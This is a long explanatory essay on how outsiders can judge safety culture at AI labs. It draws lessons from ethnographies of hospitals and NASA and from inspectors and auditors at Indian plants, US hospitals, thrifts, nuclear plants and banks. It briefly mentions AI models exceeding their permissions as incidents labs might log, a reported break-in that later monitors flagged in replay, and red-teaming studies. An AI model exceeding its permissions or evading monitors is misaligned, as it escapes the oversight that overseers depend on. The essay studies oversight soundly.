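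The dismissed researchers praised OpenAI's earlier culture. Until that week, they wrote, "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. Praise from people the company has just fired is more believable than praise in a recruitment advert, but it also supports their claim that OpenAI fired them for conduct it used to welcome.

Other former employees remember less openness. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI had faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage's complaint was also about publishing. Both accounts are compatible with the 2026 letter if staff could argue freely inside the company while managers restricted what staff told the public.

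The internal memo is also favourable, but OpenAI gave it to a journalist without naming its author, so outsiders should treat it as a company statement. Testimony from someone with nothing to gain would be more persuasive, such as a former employee now at a rival lab who described a launch that OpenAI had delayed because a junior colleague objected.

### How much weight to give a statement

A statement deserves more weight if it is specific and dated, because others can then disprove it if it is false. It also deserves more weight if independent evidence supports it, or if the speaker gave something up to make it. The same standards apply to praise and criticism.

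| Statement | Specific and dated? | Independent support | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to warn" letter, on recklessness | No | Little in the letter itself | Some risk, lower for those who stayed anonymous |
| Kokotajlo, on limits to publishing | Partly | Brundage made a similar complaint | He had been ready to give up his shares |
| Wang, on the executive's email | Yes | IT records could confirm it, but are not public | Low, as OpenAI already knew she had opened the email |
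| OpenAI, on repeated policy violations | No | The reported phone checks, in part | None; the claim defends the company |
| Two employees, on poor monitoring | Yes, though without an exact date | The later break-in, in part | Unknown |

Dozens of articles repeated the three researchers' claims, but most drew on the same letter and social media posts, so they should count as one account. Kokotajlo's and Brundage's accounts are closer to independent, since the two worked on different things and left months apart, although each may have heard the other's complaints.

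Giving something up in order to speak publicly is evidence of sincerity. Kokotajlo was willing to give up his shares, so he probably did not invent his concerns. He could still be wrong about why other people left OpenAI, and he acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them.

The reported warning about monitoring is the most useful of these statements. The employees gave it before the break-in, so hindsight cannot have shaped it, and it describes a specific choice between safety and a schedule. On the day of the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the break-in, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests better monitoring could have helped, although the engineers who built the new monitors already knew what had happened. The main weakness of this evidence is that the exchange reached the public through a newspaper report and then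 a letter from politicians. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal messages could check whether the employees gave the warning and how the executives replied.

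## What ethnographers learn by staying

Ethnographers spend a long time among a group of people and record what they do as well as what they say. Anthropologists developed the method in societies unfamiliar to them, and sociologists have since used it in hospitals, laboratories and control rooms. An ethnographer who sat in a meeting has notes from that day, while people who describe it months later may misremember it or have a reason to slant their account.

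### How the method works

A study of English hospitals illustrates the main steps. Between 2009 and 2011, more than 200 intensive care units joined Matching Michigan, a programme to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes how a research team watched some of these units at work.

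The team chose units that differed in size, location and type of patient, and needed approval from an ethics committee and from each site. It gained access to 17 units in the programme and two that had stayed out. Two researchers observed for about 910 hours, or roughly 48 hours per unit. Other ethnographers spend longer in fewer places. *Coopting regulation*, for example, draws on 17 months in one bioscience laboratory. A long stay lets researchers see how the same people handle a recurring problem. They can tell which habits are local by visiting many sites.

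The observers wrote field notes on how staff inserted and looked after the lines. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* reports that they also recorded occasions when someone challenged a colleague over a risk to a patient. Interviews with 98 staff let them compare what people said with what they did. One senior doctor stressed that staff had to be vigilant about how long lines stayed in. The field notes confirm that this doctor checked, but the observer did not see other senior doctors being as vigilant. A questionnaire might not have shown this difference, because all of them might have agreed that they removed lines promptly.

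One researcher then sorted the notes and transcripts into themes, two others checked the sorting, and the team looked for cases that contradicted its explanations. Comparing sites also showed that practices varied considerably between units, although most staff believed their own were typical. An ethnographer who visited only one unit would have heard from almost everyone that its practices were typical, and would have had little reason to doubt it.

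### How an ethnographer differs from an auditor

An auditor checks whether an organisation meets a standard, while an ethnographer tries to explain why people act as they do and can change the question when something unexpected turns up. Dixon-Woods and colleagues wrote that their study "was not an audit" and did not produce precise estimates of compliance, but they found that staff in only eight of the 17 units in the programme understood that they should use the safety checklist during the procedure, not fill it in afterwards. An auditor who looked only at completed forms could have missed the difference. Such an auditor could also miss that an AI lab had filled in its launch checklist after deciding to launch.

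Ethnographers usually keep the right to publish their own conclusions, and in return they often disguise the site and the people. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study inside an AI company, reports that the company checked the manuscript for confidential business information but did not edit or block the findings.

Disguising an organization's identity works less well for frontier labs because there are so few of them. Staff might be less frank if the ethnographer named the lab. If the ethnographer successfully hid its identity, readers would learn how a frontier lab makes decisions but could not use the study to judge any particular company.

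Independence varies from study to study. A charity, the Health Foundation, funded the hospital research, so no hospital paid for it, but one of the researchers, Julian Bion, had also helped lead Matching Michigan. The study still criticises the programme's design, although a team without this connection might have been harsher. *Engaged AI Governance* has the company's own AI governance officer as its first author, so an outside researcher helped run the central workshop and took separate notes.

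Unlike inspectors with enforcement powers, ethnographers cannot make anyone hand over a document. This may make staff more willing to talk to them, but it also lets a company keep them out of sensitive meetings.

### How hospitals counted their infections

Matching Michigan required each unit to report its central line infections every month. In "What counts?" (2012), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues examined how the units produced those figures, using about 855 hours of observation and 93 interviews in the 17 participating units, plus 29 telephone interviews.

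Every unit had the same written definitions, but staff applied them differently. In a blog post with the same title, Dixon-Woods (2013) explained that the programme used two standards of evidence. A "catheter-related" infection required two blood samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body, both positive for the same organism. A "catheter-associated" infection required only one sample and a doctor's judgement about the source. Many laboratories were not equipped for the stricter test, so most reported infections depended on a doctor's judgement.

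Doctors also differed in how many samples they sent for analysis, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections. Some units left out patients who had a line for only a few hours after heart surgery, because their risk was low. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after complex surgery. Dixon-Woods told Infection Control Today (2012) that doctors sometimes treated a patient for a line infection but wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. An infection that was treated could therefore be missing from the statistics.

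Suppose, for example, that the patients in a unit have lines in for a total of 2,000 days, and doctors treat six of them for suspected line infections. If the unit reports all six, its rate is 3 per 1,000 days. If it reports only the three confirmed by two blood samples, the rate is 1.5. If it also excludes low-risk surgical patients, who account for 500 of the days and none of the infections, the rate rises to 2. The patients received the same care in each case, but the differences between these rates are large compared with the programme's final average of 1.48 infections per 1,000 days.

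Dixon-Woods and colleagues found little evidence that staff were manipulating the figures, and described the variation as "largely artless rather than artful". Staff who wanted to hide infections might have avoided doing so in front of a researcher, so the study cannot rule out all manipulation. But even without manipulation, ordinary differences in sampling and judgement made the figures hard to compare. The researchers concluded that league tables and financial penalties based on such figures were probably inappropriate. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) gave policymakers similar advice.

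The ethnographers found that staff in the hospitals made many small decisions that determined a result before anyone reported it. The theory of disclosure leaves these decisions out, because it assumes that a company already knows its result and decides whether to reveal it. AI labs face similar decisions when they count safety incidents. One lab might log every occasion when a model exceeded its permissions, while another logs only those that caused damage. The first would report more incidents even if its models behaved better. A low count is therefore weak evidence of a strong safety culture unless the lab also publishes its counting rules and the number of borderline cases it excluded.

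Having someone outside the team do the counting would also help. The original programme, in Michigan, asked infection control staff independent of the intensive care units to report the rates, while the English programme let each unit choose its own method.

The observers also saw how units responded to their infection rates. Some dismissed a high rate as bad data, much as Lab B blamed its test. Others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to change, even when their data were too poor to support that. Staff in one unit had assumed they had no real problem until they discovered that their rate was high. They accepted the figure, a group of senior doctors and nurses changed how the unit worked, and the rate fell to zero. The published statistics would have shown only the rates, but how a unit responds to an unwelcome rate reveals more about its culture.

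### Looking for problems or for reassurance

*Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues, 2013), a larger study, found a similar contrast among hospital managers. It followed a scandal at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, where serious failures in care had gone undetected and uncorrected. The study combined seven smaller ones. The researchers observed wards and clinics for more than 650 hours, interviewed 197 people from board members to front-line staff, and spoke to 107 senior figures in and around the National Health Service (NHS). They also surveyed 621 clinical teams and read 793 sets of board minutes.

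Virtually everyone the researchers interviewed was firmly committed to safe, high-quality care. People said "I am committed to safety" in good organisations and bad ones, so the statement was almost no evidence of which kind they worked in. Managers differed in how they looked for information. In one pattern, which the researchers called "problem-sensing", managers listened to staff and patients, visited wards unannounced and sometimes briefly swapped roles with front-line workers. When they found a problem, they often tried to fix the system as well as hold individuals to account.

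In the opposite pattern, "comfort-seeking", managers concentrated on showing outsiders that they complied, favoured good news and sometimes dismissed critical staff as "whining". They collected plenty of data but learned little from it. They also tended to blame front-line staff for poor care, while those staff blamed weak systems and a shortage of people. Managers at a comfort-seeking AI lab could have an impressive dashboard of safety metrics and still not know what worried their engineers.

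Board minutes were one of the few ways to see priorities without visiting. Over 18 months, the researchers counted 144 innovations in the minutes of 71 boards. More than half were meant to increase productivity, and only 14 concerned safety. Minutes record what boards formally adopted, so they may miss improvements that began on the wards. An outsider with access to a lab's board papers could still make a similar count.

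The researchers also found that outside bodies had created "priority thickets" of dense, overlapping demands. Some organisations responded with forms and procedures that seemed meant mainly to show compliance. New disclosure laws could have the same effect on AI labs if several regulators ask for similar reports in different formats.

The summary paper contains little of the raw evidence. It does not report how many organisations fell into each pattern, or test whether comfort-seeking ones harmed more patients. Its best statistical support is the indirect finding that hospitals whose staff described a supportive climate tended to have lower death rates, though good results could also have improved the climate. The contrast is therefore more useful as a guide to what an observer should look for than as evidence of what causes accidents.

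### What an archive can reveal

Organisations can also miss a problem without anyone seeking comfort. A chapter hosted by NHS Providers links comfort-seeking to "structural secrecy", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* accident. The term means that the way an organisation divides up work and passes on information hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything.

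Vaughan studied NASA's decisions years later, through its records. The presidential commission on the accident could demand every document about the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and it later deposited its evidence in the US National Archives. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), Vaughan describes using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the interviewees had never testified before the commission.

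Vaughan began with newspaper accounts of the commission's hearings and then turned to its 250-page summary, which suggested that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. In the thirteenth month, Vaughan compared three of the most controversial supposed violations with NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had complied with the rules. For example, commission members were angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint, which they took to mean ignoring it. At NASA, a launch constraint triggered an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review.

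Other words also had a local meaning. In a 1985 memo, an engineer warned of "catastrophe", but NASA used that word as an official category for the possible failure of more than 700 shuttle parts, so managers did not read it as an alarm. When staff wanted to convey real concern, they spoke of "a bad day". The commission also quoted a 1977 memo as calling the booster design unacceptable, but the memo used that word for leaving the design unchanged.

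The records showed that warnings weakened as they moved up the pre-launch review. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the same material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts had disappeared. External safety regulators inspected too rarely to see the pattern, and they heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious.

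An outsider who read Lab B's internal messages could make the same mistake as the commission, and think that rescoring a failed test broke a rule when the lab's procedures allow it. It would be more worrying if everyone had followed the procedure and the warning had still disappeared. The lab would then need to change the procedure, and dismissing whoever rescored the test would achieve little.

Vaughan's account could be too sympathetic to NASA. But the documents are public, so others can check the account against them, as Vaughan checked the commission's.

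The archive existed because NASA documented its decisions thoroughly and a disaster forced the records into the open. Vaughan also needed interviews because the archive was not enough on its own. Two engineers who had worked on the O-rings helped her with the technical material by telephone over the years. An AI lab's chat logs might contain more detail than NASA's memos, but if staff expect outsiders to read the logs, they may discuss sensitive matters in person or in disappearing messages. For a later book on air traffic control, Vaughan did fieldwork in four facilities, according to the American Sociological Association's Culture Section (2018).

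### What only presence showed

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous operations with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. Carriers had a strict formal hierarchy, but at sea the researchers watched decisions pass to whoever had the relevant expertise when flight operations became intense, which an organisation chart would not have shown. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck could stop operations on seeing a danger, and would not be punished for a false alarm.

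The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, so its research cannot show whether less safe ones worked in the same way. A good record may also hide close calls. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used archives to uncover serious near misses in the control of US nuclear weapons, none of which had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion.

A clean record was also misleading at the American university that *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) calls Eastern University. The university had more than 500 laboratories and, in fifty years, no record of a toxic spill, radioactive leak or improper disposal of hazardous material. In 1999 federal inspectors spent five days there and recorded more than 3,000 violations of environmental rules, or about six per laboratory. The number of violations does not show how dangerous they were, but it does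 show that outsiders had learned little about daily practice from the clean record.

The university responded with a new safety management system, and Huising and Silbey followed it for six years. The university's leaders were sincere and spent heavily, but practice still departed from the rules because no procedure could anticipate everything that happened in a laboratory. Front-line safety managers kept the departures small by asking questions across departments, piecing together what different people told them and working out practical compromises. Middle and senior managers did not see this work, even though compliance depended on it.

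A gap between policy and practice persisted at Eastern despite real commitment to safety, so finding one at an AI lab should barely change an outsider's view of that lab's commitment. An outsider would learn more by finding out whether anyone knows about the gap and has time to work on it. Huising and Silbey found that front-line managers needed unscheduled time for this work, and a lab rushing to release a model may have little to spare. Outsiders who interview only executives could miss these managers.

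*Constructing consequences for non-compliance in academic laboratories* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) describes how professors' status and the difficulty of understanding their work helped shield them from the safety rules. A celebrated AI researcher might be similarly protected. An observer could test this by watching what happens when a junior safety engineer asks that researcher to stop an experiment.

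### Objections to ethnography

Critics of ethnography often point out that one site cannot represent an industry. Vaughan replied by comparing different kinds of organisation to find processes they share, such as the way bad news shrinks as it moves upwards. These comparisons can suggest what to look for at an AI lab, but somebody still has to check whether the same processes occur there. The hospital team reduced the problem by visiting 19 units, but it could not say how common each response was across England because it had not chosen the units at random.

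Observers may also come to like their hosts, and the hosts may use them for their own purposes. Crooked Timber's *Observers Observed* (2023) describes a graduate student who studied a Silicon Valley research institute while the institute, attracted by the student's outside perspective, studied the student. A second researcher can challenge a sympathetic interpretation, as the hospital team's checks allowed. But sympathy does not always cause error. The Challenger commission was hostile by the end of its hearings, and it misunderstood rules that insiders could have explained.

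Confident organisations are more likely to let a researcher in, so favourable findings generalise less well than unfavourable ones. Huising and Silbey deliberately chose a committed university, so the problems they found there probably exist in less committed places too. If an ethnographer reported good practice at the one lab that volunteered, readers could not assume that other labs were similar.

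Being watched can improve behaviour for a while. The hospital observers saw very good handwashing, and some of it may have been for their benefit. A longer stay helps, because people under pressure find it hard to keep up a performance. Even then, an observer cannot easily see someone decide not to raise a concern, a problem that *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals* identifies. Interviews can reveal some of these decisions. One junior doctor told the hospital researchers about inserting central lines with only a pair of gloves, because a senior doctor insisted on doing it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected.

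Slow publication is the most serious objection to studying AI labs this way. Vaughan's book on *Challenger* appeared ten years after the accident, and the paper on how intensive care staff challenged one another came out in 2017, six years after the programme ended. In that time, an AI lab would have replaced its models many times and perhaps most of its managers. A late study could still be useful, because underlying assumptions change more slowly than models. Vaughan recalls in *NASA Revisited* that after NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, the accident investigators asked her for help with their report and NASA later asked her for advice. But someone deciding whether to trust next month's release would need faster evidence, such as short interim reports during the ethnographer's stay.

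### Researchers and journalists inside AI companies

Technology companies have employed ethnographers for decades. Intel hired its first anthropologist in 1997, according to Crooked Timber. But outsiders who want to study safety work usually have to settle for interviews. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on 22 interviews about red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), partly because companies often keep this work confidential, which limits the chances to watch it. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Testers can explain in an interview how they choose their attacks, but they may not know what managers did with the results.

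Ethics teams have been somewhat easier to study. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to make ethics a priority at companies organised around product launches, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They also took a personal risk when they raised problems. The interviews are useful evidence about safety under deadline pressure, but they come from the people who felt ignored, and the researchers did not watch the launch decisions.

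For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a researcher joined a language model team for 12 weeks, attended its meetings and informal discussions, and could follow how developers and teaching experts decided what counted as good performance. The governance officer who conducted *Engaged AI Governance* had an employee's access, but the study centred on a workshop with eight colleagues. Both projects show that an AI company can accommodate a researcher who intends to publish. Neither examined a decision to release a frontier model despite a possible catastrophic risk.

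Other ethnographers have studied the community around the labs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found close networks that relied heavily on trust and reputation, and warned that members might think too much alike. Lab staff and outside evaluators often come from this same community. An evaluator with inside access may therefore overlook assumptions they share with the lab, which a hospital ethnographer or a nuclear inspector might notice.

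Journalists have entered at least one frontier lab. The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* describes Anthropic's efforts to understand how its models work, and calls both the company and its models black boxes. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* profiles Anthropic's societal impacts team, whose members are close friends and feel comfortable disagreeing. The profile is decent evidence that one small team can argue openly among themselves, but much weaker evidence that they could persuade executives to delay a launch.

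The writer Jasmine Sun has studied the labs' social world by going to parties and conferences and interviewing people off the record, as Zershaaneh Qureshi describes. Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that many people in the industry believe the path of the technology is already set. They reason that if their own lab stopped, its competitors would carry on. This could be one of the underlying assumptions that Schein thought most important, and people may admit it more readily at a party than in an official interview. But Sun's account cannot show how often people base decisions on this belief, or whether it is stronger at some labs than others. To find out, a researcher would have to attend launch meetings at more than one lab and record who mentions a competitor when a safety test fails, and what the others do next.

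## Inspectors and auditors on site

Unlike ethnographers, inspectors and auditors can make an organisation lose its licence or customers, so the people they visit have reasons to behave better than usual, hide things or try to win the visitor over. Researchers have measured some of these effects at factories, hospitals and savings banks. Nuclear plants, large banks and airlines have had observers on site for decades. Charnock and colleagues cite the nuclear and banking schemes as precedents for embedded assessments of AI labs.

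### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though the regulator could disqualify a dishonest auditor and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

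*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of a different arrangement, run with the regulator's help. The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

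Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that still chose their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The table compares what auditors reported with what the colleges measured.

| Readings | Old rules | Trial scheme |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants, within the limit according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
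| Airborne particles, just under the limit according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles, just under the limit according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported most plants as just clean enough to pass, which was less likely to attract attention than a spotless result. Assuming they never failed a reading that was within the limit, they passed roughly 65% of the readings that were really over it, compared with about 14% in the trial scheme. A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the old rules and 7 in the trial. If a regulator had initially thought a plant 50% likely to be within the limit, a pass would have raised that to 61% under the old rules and 88% in the trial.

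In the second year of the trial, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the scheme than at plants outside it, so the trial's results did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Anyone judging an auditor's report should therefore ask who hired the auditor, even if the auditor has a good reputation. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to matter more in markets with few auditors, but they doubt that it is enough without oversight.

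About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found less pollution at the plants in the scheme. The average fall was about a fifth of a standard deviation, or closer to a tenth when a few extreme readings are given less weight. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Managers cut pollution where an honest report was most likely to bring a severe penalty. The trial is therefore evidence of how they responded to the prospect of punishment, but we can't infer from it whether they cared about pollution itself.

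The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. A larger problem in applying the scheme to AI labs is that a back-check needs something two people can measure separately. Nobody can measure a lab's culture that way, although a second team could review the same incident records and see whether it reached the same conclusions.

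### Patient deaths during hospital inspections

Inspections can also change the behaviour that inspectors come to see. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months, and a hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes how Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and colleagues at Harvard used these visits to measure this effect. Using records from 2008 to 2012, they compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Hospitals could not choose the week, and the two groups of patients were similar, so the inspection is the most likely explanation for a difference in deaths.

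About 7.0% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in 800 admissions. At major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points, or about one in 260. The true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice these estimates.

Infection rates and most other safety measures that inspectors care about did not change noticeably. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more alert because someone was watching, but hospital records do not show what staff did differently. Deaths returned to their usual level soon after the inspectors left.

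An inspector who judged a hospital by that week alone would have seen somewhat better care than patients usually got. Behaviour may have changed much more than deaths did, since most patients would have survived either way. The study did not measure culture, so it cannot show whether hospitals with a strong culture changed less. Staff who are always careful should have less room to improve. But deaths fell most at teaching hospitals, which the researchers say may be because these hospitals have more staff and prepare harder for accreditation. If so, a large change during an inspection may reflect money and preparation as much as everyday carelessness.

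AI labs are well funded and could prepare thoroughly for a visit. An evaluator could check for this by comparing records from the visit with records from before and after it. For example, if staff answered safety alerts in an hour during the visit but took a day the month before, the slower response would be the better guide to normal practice.

### Lenders that lost their supervisors

In September 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. These lenders mainly financed homes. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and most of those who stayed were clerical staff. That left two field supervisors for nearly 500 lenders, and examinations fell sharply. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, used the move as a natural experiment because it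 was unrelated to the lenders' condition.

Before the move, risky property loans and investments made up about 7.5% of the assets of the federally chartered thrifts in the district. Over the next two years, that share rose 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at thrifts elsewhere under the same regulations. Early in 1986, other districts lent Dallas 250 staff for six weeks of examinations, and the extra risk-taking stopped. Thrifts in the district also failed more often, and each failure cost the public insurance fund more. Falling oil prices in Texas at the time are unlikely to explain this, because Kandrac and Schlusche found no similar pattern in the failures of local commercial banks, which had different supervisors. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also reports that the thrifts grew faster and relied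 more on low-quality capital.

Managers' values are unlikely to have changed much in a few months. More probably, supervision had been keeping some managers from making loans they already wanted to make. An outsider who studied the thrifts' accounts in 1982 could have mistaken the effect of supervision for the managers' own caution. Good conduct under a powerful supervisor is therefore weak evidence of how an organisation would behave without one. The results are averages, however, so some thrifts may have kept lending carefully after the supervisors left. Those would be the ones with a strong culture of their own, but the study did not try to identify them.

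Other research suggests that supervision does more than restrain managers. Granja and Leuz found in *The Death of a Regulator* that when stricter supervisors took over from a later thrift regulator, the banks' lending to small businesses rose by about 10%, especially at banks that changed their management practices. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans but were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

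### Inspectors who stay at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors permanently at the power plants it regulates. The scheme began with a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and the NRC now assigns at least two resident inspectors to each plant. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and watch them work. Federal rules require plants to give NRC staff "unfettered access". Under NRC guidance, resident inspectors should spend at least 50 hours a year at each site late at night, at weekends or on holidays, to see what happens when managers are away.

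Inspectors who work at one nuclear plant for years may start to think like its staff. The NRC therefore limits resident inspectors to seven years at a plant (NRC, 2022) and discourages them from attending social events with plant employees. The limit used to be five years. The NRC judged that the shorter limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but planned to try seven years as a better balance between objectivity and experience (NRC, 1997). Inspectors who have been at a plant longer are more likely to have friends there, but also to notice problems such as a pump that sounds different from last year.

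### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors when it came close to a serious accident. In March 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's six-inch-thick steel lid. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the lid, down to a thin steel lining not designed to hold pressure. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

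GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that NRC inspectors had seen several warning signs. Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998. A faulty valve caused much of it, but leakage was still more than double the old rate after FirstEnergy repaired the valve. The NRC did not pursue the leakage because it was below the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute. Plant staff had seldom needed to clean boric acid off the air coolers before, but they did so 28 times in less than three years, and the job became routine maintenance. Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times. NRC inspection reports called such problems a "distraction to plant personnel".

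During a shutdown in 2000, a FirstEnergy official reportedly showed one of the two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs but told GAO they would not have seemed important at the time. He assumed FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had, but the cleaning was incomplete.

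The inspectors had access, but they did not know what the rust meant. They did not fully pass on what they saw, so it never reached a specialist who might have understood it. The regional inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's check of the lid in 2000 did not know about the NRC's own warnings on boric acid. The regional office was short of staff, and it gave Davis-Besse less attention because it considered FirstEnergy a "good performer". New rules in 2000 then limited inspection reports to issues that were more than minor, and the leak no longer appeared in them.

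Inspectors and plant staff also shared an assumption of the kind Schein described. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that in 1993 the industry concluded, and the NRC agreed, that someone would notice leaking tubes before they caused serious corrosion. An inspector who believed this had little reason to treat a small leak as urgent. According to the summary in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC's own task force blamed the NRC and the industry, as well as the owner, for not following up what they already knew.

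Matching inspectors to plants more carefully might have helped. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports a survey in which 19% of respondents thought the NRC did not properly consider expertise when it assigned resident inspectors. A former instructor at the NRC's training centre, who wrote the article, recalls a student with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor whom the NRC had assigned to the other type.

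Hindsight makes the signs at Davis-Besse look clearer than they were. Plant staff write several hundred problem reports every month, and inspectors have time to follow up only some of them. One missed problem is also weak evidence of how many others inspectors catch, because a leak repaired early rarely makes the news.

Even so, inspectors could have learned something about the plant's culture without understanding corrosion. Staff had repeatedly cleaned the same equipment without finding the cause, and had come to accept this as normal. GAO recommended that the NRC develop a way to detect such early signs of declining safety. The NRC refused, arguing that getting involved in those parts of a plant's operations would amount to managing it. That worry is reasonable, since an operator who waits for the inspector's opinion may take less responsibility. But an inspector who checks only whether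 each reading is within its limit will not notice when staff have stopped asking why the readings have changed. The NRC did later monitor safety culture at Davis-Besse, and in 2009 it was satisfied that FirstEnergy had dealt with its organisational problems.

In April 2026 the NRC approved a plan to carry out nuclear security inspections with about half the previous resources (NRC, *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*). The agency says it will concentrate on the most important issues. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Edwin Lyman objects that inspectors will only watch exercises that the plants run themselves. If he is right, inspectors will still be present but will have less influence over what they see. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee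 (2026) asks the NRC to justify this and many other changes.

### Bank examiners and regulatory capture

US regulators have also long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. The main worry has been regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong. For his 2009 report, Beim interviewed about two dozen people, most of them New York Fed staff. They described examiners who deferred to the banks, partly because the examiners needed the banks' cooperation to get information and thought being friendly would get them more. Some examiners were also afraid to contradict their superiors. One interviewee recalled seeing capture set in within their first three weeks on the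 job.

In 2011 the New York Fed hired the lawyer Carmen Segarra as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts. In one, a senior supervisor calls a Goldman deal "legal but shady", but the examiners then question the bank about it only gently.

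The recordings are more reliable than memory, but Segarra chose when to record and journalists chose what to publish. The New York Fed denied that her findings had led to her dismissal, and a judge threw out her lawsuit without a trial. Examiners may also have asked gentle questions deliberately, to keep the bank talking. Beim's interviews make capture a more plausible explanation, because the people he spoke to described similar deference two years before Segarra arrived. However, they were a small group giving their opinions about a crisis in hindsight.

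Both accounts are mainly about the culture of the supervisors, which matters because a problem that a junior inspector notices is useful to outsiders only if senior colleagues let it into the report. The same applies to the organisations that send evaluators into AI labs. A reader could ask how these organisations settle disagreements within a team, and whether a dissenting evaluator can publish a separate opinion.

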